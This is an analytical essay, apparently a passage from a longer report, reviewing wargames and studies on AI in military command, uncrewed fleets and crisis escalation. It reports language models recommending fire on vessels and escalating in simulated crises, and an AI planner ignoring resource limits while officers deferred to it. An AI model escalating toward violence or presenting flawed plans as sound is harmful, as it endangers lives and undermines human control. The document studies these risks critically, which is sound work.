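If software can draft a plan in under a minute, a headquarters might manage with fewer people. Benjamin Jensen, who also wrote about the Mosaic games at Marine Corps University, argues this in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025). Staffs have grown to handle more information, and their members now spend much of their time coordinating with one another. Large command posts are also easy to find and hit, as the Russian army learned in Ukraine.

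*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, by Jensen and Strohmeyer, compares three possible replacements for the existing military staff. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research institute, published it in July 2025. Under its proposals, AI agents do much of the staff's work. These are programs that carry out a series of tasks by themselves to reach a goal.

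| Design | What the AI agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | One agent for each staff section, such as intelligence or logistics, passes its results to the others | A small team in each section reviews its agent's work |
| Relational | Rival groups of agents each write a complete plan within seconds | The commander sets the tasks and chooses between the plans |
| Adaptive | A planning agent drafts options, and operations agents keep correcting them as conditions change | A small staff guides the planning agent, and the commander decides |

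Suppose a brigade has to hold a river line. In the networked staff, the intelligence agent predicts where the enemy will cross, and the artillery agent uses that prediction to propose targets and checks them against the ammunition left. In the relational staff, one group of agents plans a defence along the river while another plans to strike first, and the commander compares the two plans. In the adaptive staff, officers and the planning agent work out a defence based on the terrain and past battles. The operations agent then adjusts it for supplies, unit readiness and the enemy's likely approach.

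Jensen and Strohmeyer see weaknesses in two of these designs. The networked staff may fail if the links between its agents break, and human review could slow it down. The relational staff depends heavily on a commander with enough experience to ask the right questions. They prefer the adaptive staff because its feedback loops let people and software keep revising the plan, which should help it survive attacks on its networks. But constant revision makes it less clear what the commander has approved. If the operations agent has changed the plan twenty times since the commander agreed to it, somebody has to decide which of those changes were large enough to need new approval.

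Jensen and Strohmeyer took the three designs from theories in sociology and developed them with language models and three workshops of experienced officers. To rank the designs, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to evaluate each one against three campaigns from Chinese military doctrine: a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing on an island. The adaptive staff scored highest with every model and in every campaign.

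So the ranking shows only how three language models rated designs for a staff, which is much weaker evidence than a contest between real staffs would be. The agreement between the models adds less than it seems to, because they learned from much of the same text and may share biases. All three might rate a description full of feedback and adaptation highly whether or not such a staff would work. Jensen and Strohmeyer also conclude that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than large traditional ones. To establish that, they would need officers in both kinds of staff to plan against the same enemy.

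The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which supplies planning software to the armed forces. But Jensen and Strohmeyer treat the question as open and call for several years of wargames in which different staff designs compete. Scale AI likewise argues, in a paper on wargaming, that senior leaders still lack "credible proof" of which tools improve planning.

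### A fictional crisis and two real exercises

The Army War College games that Wilcox and Metcalf describe come closer to that kind of test, since real officers used a language model to plan. Their article opens with a scene they say is fictional, in which an AI called ARGUS detects drones over the Baltic states, reports 98.7 per cent confidence and gives a lieutenant colonel sixty seconds to authorise fire. The scene illustrates what worries Wilcox and Metcalf, but it is not evidence that officers would give in to such pressure.

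Their findings come from two events in July 2025. On 18 July, students on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific with Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran the language model GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using AI at the start, but the players turned to it as soon as they could. This was the game in which the software's plan ignored limits on resources and a player defended it anyway. The team took thirty minutes of play to notice the flaw and nearly lost the game because of the delay.

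Those thirty minutes are the closest any of these trials came to measuring how long people take to catch a machine's mistake. The figure comes from a single team, whose players were busy with the game rather than reviewing the plan line by line. Even so, a team that took half an hour to find a basic flaw in one plan would get through only a small part of a list of 300.

On 1 July, Army officers training as strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the officers nor the software brought up Taiwan, and the person running the exercise noticed the gap. This suggests that software working from a group's own papers may not reveal what the group has overlooked. Wilcox and Metcalf go further, concluding that generative AI, because of how it works, cannot reason about situations without precedent. One exercise can't support such a broad claim. Taiwan is also a familiar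 consideration in a crisis with China, and the officers missed it too.

The students' final proposal, though, was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation. The two events therefore give mixed evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well have noticed the resource limits or mentioned Taiwan. But better software could also make players more likely to say, as one did, "The machine said it was okay," because they would have fewer reasons to doubt it. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before consulting the AI, and to work without it whenever they no longer understand the plan. A headquarters that had cut its staff to a handful of people would have trouble following that advice during a battle.

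## Uncrewed fleets in a confrontation between great powers: two strategic games

When two great powers send uncrewed fleets into the same sea, their leaders have to work out what the other side's machines are doing and whether anyone intended it. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND studied this problem in a wargame about a conflict in East Asia, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In that game, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led, two moves later, to a missile attack on crewed fleets. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, draws on a later exercise about rules that might prevent this kind of escalation. The exercise suggested that such rules would help most in ordinary times and might not survive a serious crisis.

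Both games are about deterrence, which means persuading an opponent that an action would bring it more harm than benefit. The United States also tries to deter attacks on its allies, which is called extended deterrence. A threat deters an opponent only if the opponent notices it, understands it and believes it. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* puts the effectiveness of a threat "in the eye of the beholder".

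### RAND's game, move by move

In December 2020, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, published an article describing the game's moves. The game is set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all have large numbers of autonomous systems. These include vehicles, weapons and software such as Laoshi, a central AI system that advises Chinese commanders. China let AI make many of its battlefield decisions but still had crews aboard much of its fleet. The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and sent more uncrewed craft into the area.

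China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi. The attack had little effect because China had not modernised its carriers much, so the ship presumably did not depend heavily on Laoshi.

The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China then began a limited blockade of Japan, in which the AI directed one destroyer to close one port. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in the blockade, which failed.

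After that failure, China escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, which put merchant ships at risk as well as warships. It also used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank as a result. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their autonomous aircraft.

Up to this point nobody had died. The United States and Japan then decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus, which caused damage and casualties despite the missile defences. The fleets withdrew beyond missile range and China declared victory. When the game ended, the American side said its next step might have been an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

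### What made the conflict grow

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately and the other takes the action as more serious than intended. CNAS gives the example of Germany's march through Belgium in 1914. Germany had planned the march but did not expect Britain to declare war over it. Machine speed could contribute by leaving people no time to ask what an action means before their own systems respond.

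But no step in this game clearly depended on speed, since a naval exercise, a blockade and a submarine campaign all take days or weeks. The Sasakawa article puts more weight on two other causes. The American side could not tell what China's AI was trying to achieve with one destroyer, and attacking a machine seemed less serious than attacking people.

The second cause fits the moves better. China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed cargo ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft carried little risk because nobody was aboard. The United States and Japan responded to a blockade they saw starting to work. This is inadvertent escalation in the strict sense, and it could happen just as easily if every decision took a week. The AI's strange one-ship blockade, by contrast, failed.

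The United States and Japan kept people in charge and exposed machines to attack, yet they were the first to kill anyone when they responded to the loss of machines by killing a submarine's crew. This is awkward for RAND's wider argument. According to the Sasakawa article, RAND considered escalation less likely when people decide and machines are exposed, because people can stop and think and nobody has to avenge a machine. It considered escalation extremely likely when machines decide and people are exposed. The missile attack that followed the loss of the submarine's crew does support the point about exposure.

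But the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting for most of the game, while China chose when to escalate. If other games produced the same pattern, governments would face pressure to hand more decisions to machines, even if they believed this to be dangerous.

RAND would have needed to play the same crisis with ordinary fleets to show how much of the escalation came from the machines. An older game gives a rough idea of what might have happened, and it shows that a dispute over islands can end in missile attacks without any machine misunderstanding anything. The Long Term Strategy Group (2014) had human players represent the United States, Japan and China in a simulation set in 2020. China seized two Japanese islands at night. The United States hesitated until China launched missiles, then committed itself fully under its treaty with Japan.

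RAND's conclusions also rest on a single sequence of moves. If that sequence had only a one-in-ten chance of occurring, players who saw it in their only game could not know that it was unusual. According to CSIS's *Report Launch*, the institute ran its game about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan 26 times, although it varied the scenario. In 26 games, a one-in-ten sequence would have a 94 per cent chance of turning up at least once (1 − 0.9²⁶), but probably only two or three times, so the designers could see that it was rare.

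Laoshi was a surrogate AI, so its order to blockade one port with one destroyer shows what someone thought an AI might do. The American players' confusion is better evidence, because they were real people trying to understand a move that did not look like one a human admiral would order. RAND called its report exploratory and recommended more games at the operational and strategic levels.

### Why a crew can protect a ship

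RAND found that crewed ships and aircraft may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, cites an older version of this reasoning, the strategist Glenn Snyder's comparison of troops stationed abroad to a "plate-glass window" that an attacker has to smash. In 1961 the United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin. The brigade could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but Moscow would have had to kill American soldiers to take it, and could expect the United States to go to war over them. An attacker could destroy an uncrewed boat in the same position without killing a crew, and so with much less risk of war.

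The game also suggested that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. This seems to contradict the previous one, but a distinction Sacks takes from the political scientist James Fearon helps reconcile the two findings. A government can show resolve by "sinking costs", which means paying in advance to put forces in place, or by "tying hands", which means making it politically very hard not to respond to an attack.

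Suppose the United States replaces a destroyer near Japan with twenty uncrewed vessels that together carry as many missiles. Japan may feel no less protected, since it can see that Washington has spent a lot of money and kept the same firepower in place. China may also accept that Washington cares about Japan, but expect it to overlook the loss of one or two vessels. The new force would still show commitment, but attacks on it would be less likely to draw the United States into a war. RAND treated the effect on allies as an open question, and one game could not settle how a real Japanese government would feel about such a swap.

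### Autonomy as a threat

Players in RAND's game changed the autonomy settings of their systems to show resolve. The purpose is to let the opponent see that a person no longer makes the decision. A president who threatens to fire on an approaching ship may back down when it arrives, but a machine set to fire on it will still fire.

Sacks analyzes a naval blockade by autonomous weapons that attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. Whether the threat deters an opponent depends on how reliably the weapons do what their owner intended and whether the opponent has received the warning.

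| | Opponent has received the warning | Opponent has not |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons are reliable | Tripwire: both sides know what will happen at the line | The opponent has to guess whether the weapons will fire |
| Weapons are unreliable | Bluff: the opponent believes in a line that may not hold | Brinkmanship: neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers the tripwire the most stable of the four. It is hard to reach because the opponent cannot see whether a craft is set to act autonomously. According to CNAS, outsiders cannot readily verify whether a craft is operating autonomously or under remote control, or what rules its programmers have given it for using force. A Chinese captain can see an American boat's position, its lights and perhaps its gun, but the boat looks the same in either mode, so the captain has only Washington's word for which mode it is in.

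An opponent can test what an uncrewed craft will do, but the tests are dangerous. CNAS mentions that an opponent may provoke a craft to learn how its makers programmed it. In *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, Founders Pledge expects many remotely piloted craft to have autonomous functions that take over when communications fail. An opponent could jam the link to find out whether a craft has such functions, but if it does, the jamming will activate them.

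The setting has another weakness even if the opponent believes in it. If Washington can switch its boats back to human control by radio, Beijing has little reason to think that people have really given up the decision. Removing that option makes the threat more convincing, but then nobody can call the boats off. Suppose the boats will fire on anything within five kilometres, and a Chinese frigate breaks down and drifts to within 4.8. A human captain would probably hold fire, but the boats would shoot even if the two presidents had already agreed by telephone to end the crisis.

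RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. If a frigate switched off its targeting radar and turned away slowly, another captain would easily understand the gesture, but an autonomous boat would recognize it only if a programmer had anticipated it.

Sacks considers whether unpredictable weapons deter by themselves, since an opponent may prefer not to find out what they will do. This may deter an opponent who can choose whether to approach, but not a fishing boat that wanders into the area or an opponent whose own machines do the approaching. Sacks prefers to demonstrate a new weapon openly in a large exercise, which would show China what the weapon can do, but not how somebody had set it on a particular day.

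In RAND's game the signal had no visible effect. China watched the ships with their autonomous missile defences and still blockaded a Japanese port. Missile defence was perhaps a poor choice of signal, because an automatic interceptor only threatens somebody who has already launched a missile.

### A crisis in the Spratly Islands

The CNAS exercise set its confrontation in the South China Sea in 2030. China is holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands, which several states claim, and the United States sends a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that both sides have large forces of uncrewed miniature submarines, surface vessels and aircraft. People steer many of them by remote control, and AI runs others.

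Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine commander at CNAS, drafted several sets of rules for uncrewed craft. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, then ran the exercise to test them. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project and sent someone to the workshop, participants split into groups, and each imagined how the crisis would unfold depending on which rules the two countries had agreed beforehand.

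This event, which Breaking Defense calls a wargame, was closer to a tabletop exercise because the groups discussed a crisis without having to outwit an opponent. That probably explains why the published accounts don't mention any team misreading another, which happened in RAND's game. The exercise is better evidence of what experts fear than of how a crisis would go.

The first fear concerns remote operators, who perceive much less than a captain on the bridge even when the link works. A camera may show a ship ahead but miss one coming up on the side, and the operator cannot hear a shouted warning. International rules to prevent collisions require a lookout, which a vessel with nobody aboard cannot have in the ordinary sense. People on the spot make mistakes too. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot, Wang Wei, flew into an American spy plane and died, and the American crew had to land on a Chinese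 island, where China held them for 11 days.

Shugart worries that a small accident could escalate quickly because both navies gain so much from firing first. If a fleet of eight ships fires first on a fleet of ten and sinks four, it becomes the larger fleet within minutes. The two sides would probably also disagree about who caused the accident, since China regards much of this sea as its own. China has also often declined to use military hotlines. According to CNAS, China treats them as a reward for good behaviour, while Washington considers them most useful when relations are at their worst.

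Most of the participants Founders Pledge lists came from the US government, armed forces and research institutes, or from AI companies. International diplomatic experts also took part, and some participants had recently met Chinese counterparts in unofficial talks, so the group had some idea of what Beijing might accept. But it was still a largely American group imagining Chinese reactions, which matters most when judging whether China would believe an American promise about software it cannot inspect.

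### Rules for ships without crews

Shugart's proposals are confidence-building measures, practical agreements that make military behaviour easier to predict. Their model is the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres. It made collisions rarer and less severe, though Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s.

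The agreements between the United States and China have gaps because their drafters assumed that every warship has a crew. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, also by Shugart, points out that the 2014 agreement tells commanders not to shine lasers at people, but has no rule against blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link. The agreement's definitions also appear to leave out uncrewed warships. The agreement between Washington and Moscow has a similar gap. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then hit it, which would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

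The table lists the main proposals. The last column applies CNAS's distinction between what an outsider can and cannot verify.

| Proposal | What it would do | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard signals and radio frequencies | Let a crewed ship identify and contact an uncrewed one | Yes |
| No blinding of sensors or jamming of links | Keep craft able to avoid collisions | Partly, since the source of interference may be unclear |
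| Zones where uncrewed craft must be unarmed | Make a clash there less deadly | Only where weapons are visible |
| Notice of lost control | Warn that a craft's behaviour is not deliberate | Hardly |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Keep the worst accidents impossible | No |

Signals are the easiest place to start because anyone with binoculars or a radio can tell whether the other side uses them. The unarmed zones would be harder to agree on. Shugart does not expect either country to accept permanent ones, and suggests they announce temporary zones when tension rises.

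Of the proposals, notice of lost control deals most directly with RAND's problem. If China could have said that nobody had ordered its destroyer to blockade a port, the American side would have had less to puzzle over. But a navy could also ram a ship on purpose and claim that its boat had "gone rogue", and an honest navy might hesitate to admit losing control of an armed vessel that the other side could seize. The notice would probably be more believable if a navy had used it several times in peacetime for harmless breakdowns.

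CNAS recommends letting either side suspend all the measures except the ban on nuclear weapons. That ban would then be the only measure meant to hold in a crisis, yet compliance with it is hard to check. Some restraint already exists. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. It also discusses an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum in which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning.

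Shugart thinks the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China does not. He told Breaking Defense that they would concede little, since they would probably program their craft to behave like this anyway. At least one side's craft would then be predictable, which seems likely to reduce collisions. Predictability would do less to prevent the kind of escalation in RAND's game, which came from how one side interpreted the other's attacks. Shugart also admits that China might become more suspicious of rules that Washington had written first.

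Such agreements do not stop a government that has decided to fight. India and China had promised to limit their forces along their border, and their soldiers still killed each other there in 2020. But CNAS points out that the soldiers fought with fists and clubs, and that more might have died without the agreements.

### Losses that nobody has to avenge

The exercise also produced an argument in favour of uncrewed fleets. Strategists often picture a conflict as a ladder, with each rung more violent than the last. CNAS suggests that an attack on an uncrewed craft could be a "half-rung". A government that wants to punish its opponent could sink a drone boat, and the opponent could sink one in return, without any deaths that would push either leader towards war. Shugart compares this to a pressure-release valve. Uncrewed craft might lead to more clashes, because each clash is less dangerous,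 but make a major war less likely.

For the same reason, the rules might not hold in a crisis. Leaders who want to use drones to apply aggressive pressure without bloodshed would have a reason to suspend an agreement that forbids it.

CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* reviewed how operations with uncrewed craft affect competition between navies, and found that the craft could make escalation either less likely or more likely. When a drone goes down, there is no crew to rescue and less pressure to retaliate. Commanders protecting a drone can also wait longer before they shoot, because waiting risks nobody's life. But a commander may use a drone for something too provocative to try with a crewed ship, and an opponent may attack it more readily. An operator far from the region may know less about the local commander's guidance, and senior officers may supervise that operator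 less closely because no crew is at risk.

States also have no settled customs for classifying drones. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and called it a hazard to navigation, while the United States insisted that it was a naval vessel with legal immunity. Both governments may have believed they were acting reasonably, and such disagreements can lead to inadvertent escalation.

Real cases are hard to interpret. Neither the Russian collision with an American drone in 2023 nor the collision of 2001, in which a pilot died and after which China held an American crew, led to fighting. The first case fits the half-rung idea, but in the second, something other than the lack of a crew evidently kept the two governments from going further. A better test would give many teams the same crisis and change only whether anybody was aboard the lost aircraft. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*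 describes crisis games from 2023 that used random assignment in this way, but to vary what players knew about a rival's AI.

RAND's game shows how the half-rung could fail. China at first attacked only machines. The United States and Japan might have done the same, but the submarine threatening Japan's shipping had a crew. An exchange can stay bloodless only if each side has uncrewed targets worth hitting, and China, which had modernised more slowly, still had crews in the places that mattered. The cargo ship also mattered for reasons other than lives, since a country that depends on imports cannot ignore a blockade just because the sunken ships had no crews.

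### Submarine drones off Taiwan

In November 2025 the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, ran a two-day wargame that tested some of these ideas against a live Red team. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes how Blue, playing the United States, used cheap submarine drones with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres in a crisis over Taiwan. The AI-driven drones kept radio silence to avoid detection, so Blue had to plan most of their actions in advance.

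The scenario opened when a Chinese military aircraft accidentally collided with a Taiwanese drone and crashed. Chinese fighters then shot down three more Taiwanese drones. In the first turn, Red imposed a quarantine that would send all cargo for Taiwan through Chinese ports for inspection. Blue sent submarine drones and other surveillance craft to "flood the zone" and show resolve, but Red did not change its plans.

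The drones were unlikely to have impressed Red, because their main advantage is that they are hard to see. Blue's leader concluded that they were much better for getting into position quietly than for sending signals. Aircraft and surface ships were better for signalling, and they also took pictures that Blue could publish. Autonomy settings have the same problem, since a threat cannot persuade an adversary who cannot see it.

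In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel. Soon afterwards the frigate exploded and sank, apparently after being hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. Garlauskas does not name an attacker. Red assumed that the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases on Taiwan.

Garlauskas nevertheless counts the drones' unclear origin as an advantage that limits the risk of escalation. That may be true while the drones only watch, but once a frigate has been sunk, people will want to know who did it, and Red assumed the most dangerous answer. Blue's leader acknowledged that ambiguity had less political benefit after Red made that assumption. Ambiguity can also harm an innocent party. If Taiwan or a malfunction had sunk the frigate, Washington would have struggled to prove that its own drones had not.

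Red, which played China, destroyed Blue's drones with little concern about escalation, as CNA's analysis would predict. Blue also worried little about losing them. In the third turn, Blue refused to risk its few attack submarines at the northern end of the Taiwan Strait and relied mainly on drones there. The Strait is shallow, and the referees ruled that Red could destroy the drones faster than replacements arrived. In the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan, swarms of Blue's drones sank Red's surface ships. The fighting was still getting worse when the game ended.

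The referees' judgements strongly affected the outcome. They ruled on the basis that one drone's small warhead was unlikely to do much damage to a large warship. Blue's leader later argued that this might have undervalued large numbers of drones acting as a mobile minefield. A company that develops underwater drones gave money and technical advice. It had no part in writing the report, and the conclusion that the drones would be useful but not decisive does little to promote them. Red's leader was a former US intelligence officer who had worked on China, so Red's reaction to the sunken frigate was an informed American guess at how China would respond.

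That officer thought it would matter a great deal whose drone fired. Beijing might treat an attack by a Taiwanese drone as part of a domestic conflict and avoid striking American forces, while an attack by an American drone would probably lead to a larger exchange of fire. The game did not explore who would authorise an individual lethal attack by a drone that nobody could contact. Current Pentagon restrictions might be hard to satisfy without a link to somebody authorised to release the weapon. Blue would have had to decide this before the drones submerged, perhaps weeks before anyone knew whether there would be a war.

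## Leaders in a crisis with an AI-enabled weapon: human experts and language models

In a crisis game, researchers at Stanford University asked 48 teams of national security experts to decide how far a carrier group's new AI system could act on its own. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports no sign that the experts gave the system more authority after hearing that it was more accurate. The researchers also had language models play the same game. The models made many of the same choices as the experts but imitated a team of people poorly. By 2026, researchers were arguing about why language models so often resort to nuclear weapons in crisis games.

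### A carrier group among militia boats

The game takes place in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles and up to 1,000 military trainers, and China has rehearsed an invasion. Small boats of China's maritime militia are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The militia fires on a US helicopter with light weapons, apparently without hitting it. The American crews are overworked, and their commander asks to switch on a new AI system that links all the group's defences. The system ranks targets and tells friend from foe. It can fire by itself or wait for a person's approval, and according to the briefing, full autonomy makes it 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat.

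Players take the roles of the president's second-tier advisers, including the deputy secretaries of defence and state, the deputy director of national intelligence and the commander of US forces in the region. The president wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. In the first move, the team describes the outcome it wants and recommends as many of seven possible orders as it chooses. Lamparth and colleagues later classed each order as aggressive or de-escalatory.

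| Order | Classed as |
|---|---|
| Fire at nearby Chinese vessels with any suitable weapon | Aggressive |
| The AI picks the target and fires | Aggressive |
| The AI picks the target and a person fires | Aggressive |
| A person picks the target and fires | Aggressive |
| Hold fire unless fired upon | De-escalatory |
| Hold fire without the president's approval | De-escalatory |
| Hold fire at all costs | De-escalatory |

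The designers varied the system's accuracy and its crew's training, and assigned the versions at random. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70 to 85 per cent of tests, others in 95 to 99 per cent. The crew had either basic training, much of it on computers, or thorough training that included stressful conditions.

Three days later, the president has switched the system on, whatever the team advised. An American destroyer in the system opens fire on the militia and kills Chinese fishermen. Some teams then hear that China is claiming control of the sea and air around Taiwan, while others hear that China has condemned the attack, called for calm and pulled its boats back. The teams choose among 14 responses, including diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations, a military draft and an attack.

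### What the experts chose

The latest version of the study covers 214 experts, up from 107 in the version that Lamparth and colleagues published at a conference. China's behaviour in the second move had a statistically significant effect on the experts' choices, but neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training did.

The result on accuracy is surprising, since a system that misjudges one boat in four is far more dangerous than one that misjudges one in fifty. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Most teams may also have already decided to keep a person in control, so the accuracy figure hardly mattered to them. In SIPRI's exercise, many participants considered 85 per cent accuracy too low, but nobody could control those munitions after launch.

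A later run of the game supports the second explanation. In autumn 2025, the Hoover Institution at Stanford had political staffers and China specialists in Washington play it from the Chinese side. Keating (2026), a journalist who took part as one of China's top military leaders, reports in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. They did so even though the system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. The players were a few groups of Americans imagining Chinese generals, so their caution is weak evidence of how China's leaders would act.

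For the original game, Lamparth and colleagues report how the experts' orders differed from the language models', but not the share of teams that chose each order. The experts were less likely than GPT-4 and GPT-4o to let the AI pick targets for a person to fire at. They were also less likely than any of the models to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. So the experts were warier of the AI than GPT-4 and GPT-4o were, but not more cautious about using force in general.

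RAND's East Asia game followed one group through one sequence of decisions. Here, 48 teams faced the same situation and filled in the same form, so their answers can be compared. Because the teams that faced a hostile China were chosen at random, China's behaviour is the most likely reason their responses differed from those of the other teams.

Because the script gives every team the same second move, no team faces the consequences of its own advice. Keating's group insisted on human approval, but the system still malfunctioned and killed Americans. Such a script can show how leaders respond to an accident, but not whether keeping a person in control would have prevented one.

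### A rival whose AI is a mystery

In the Stanford game, leaders decide how much to trust their own AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* looks at how leaders act when the other side has AI in its command system. In early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security took part in two tabletop exercises. They led Green, a nuclear power allied with a small state called Orange. Purple, a rival nuclear power, disputed territory at sea with Orange.

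CSIS assigned the players at random to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew how capable the AI was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

Nobody played Purple. Unknown to the players, a script made it escalate in each of the three rounds:

- In the first, players chose three responses from a menu of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, military action and economics and ranged from mild to severe.
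- In the second, Purple bombed an airfield and a naval base in Orange and killed four Green advisers. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's command network they wanted to hit.
- In the third, Purple struck Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

CSIS saw no sign of the "flash war" that some analysts fear, in which automated systems react to each other too fast for leaders to intervene. The two groups did not differ significantly in the severity of their first responses, in the parts of Purple's network they attacked or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. More than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and players in both looked for ways to slow the crisis down. Those who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking the systems that helped its leaders make decisions,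 so that Purple could not retaliate at machine speed.

The CSIS exercises compared leaders who understood a rival's AI with leaders who did not. The rival, Purple, had AI in both groups, so the exercises can't support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. CSIS suggests adding a rival without AI in future. The exercises also could not have produced a flash war, because people discussed every response and the script had already fixed Purple's next step.

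The one significant difference between the groups came in the third round, and it is a reason for concern. Players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose a more aggressive conventional attack, which some of them called "escalating to de-escalate". The informed players kept to limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. The pattern was similar in the first round, when responses in the middle of the severity scale made up 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices and 36 per cent of the informed group's. The informed players sent mild signals more often because they expected Purple's AI to notice them.

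This is consistent with the problem that an opponent cannot see autonomy settings, but the evidence is weak. CSIS reports six main comparisons between the groups. Even if the information about Purple's AI made no difference, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison came out significant at the usual 5 per cent level (1 − 0.95⁶).

CSIS also argues that an algorithm trained on past events would seldom predict war, because wars are rare. That may be true of a system that counts ship movements, but a language model learns from what people write, and people write about wars and nuclear threats far more often than they experience them.

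### Language models in the advisers' seats

Lamparth and colleagues gave their briefings to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, one model wrote the discussion among six advisers and then filled in the team's form. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

The models, like the experts, responded to China's behaviour and not to the system's accuracy. Only GPT-3.5 responded to the crew's training. GPT-3.5 made 16 of the 21 possible choices about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 also ordered fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either of the other models. The count gives opening fire, which can start a war, no more weight than gathering intelligence, so a model can match people on most choices and still differ on whether to shoot.

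The models' advice also depended on how the game was set up. Adding the president's three priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 17 percentage points more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. It may have put more weight on protecting American lives, which came first on the list. When the models wrote a longer discussion for the imaginary meeting, they chose more actions overall and were less likely to hold fire until the president approved.

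The study also found that longer discussions made the models more aggressive, but its measure of aggression is crude. It treats a person picking the target and firing as equally aggressive as an AI doing both. In the second move, everything except diplomacy and economic incentives counts as aggressive. A team that chose deterrence, diplomacy and foreign intelligence would therefore score as aggressive on balance, though many diplomats would call that a careful response. Lamparth and colleagues accept that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players. Even so, a model that selects more options than people do could get a higher score for that reason alone.

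The simulated advisers hardly argued, even when instructed to debate. Each made a short statement, usually agreeing with the others. Lamparth and colleagues then described all the advisers on a team as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, but this made no significant difference to any model's choices. This is the most damaging result for anyone who hopes to replace political players with language models. Designers invite a general and a diplomat to the same game because they expect them to disagree.

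Better models may well write better arguments, as Lamparth and colleagues expect. But running more games won't remove a model's bias. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes the hundredth weighing as wrong as the first. Eighty games with one model are more like eighty games with the same team than with eighty teams. Models may also repeat history when they should be responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

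A different version of the Stanford game had the opposite result. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game at George Mason University in December 2023, in which a human team and an AI team each advised the United States against China, played by the institute's staff. The humans kept escalating, while the AI played defensively. In the last turn, China invaded Taiwan in the AI's game but backed down in the humans', according to the institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report* (2024). One game can't establish that the AI's caution led China to invade, but it shows why a less escalatory adviser isn't automatically better.

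### Why AI players escalate

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues that added to worries about language models as players. Eight AI agents each ran an imaginary country through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. The conflict escalated at first with every model, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

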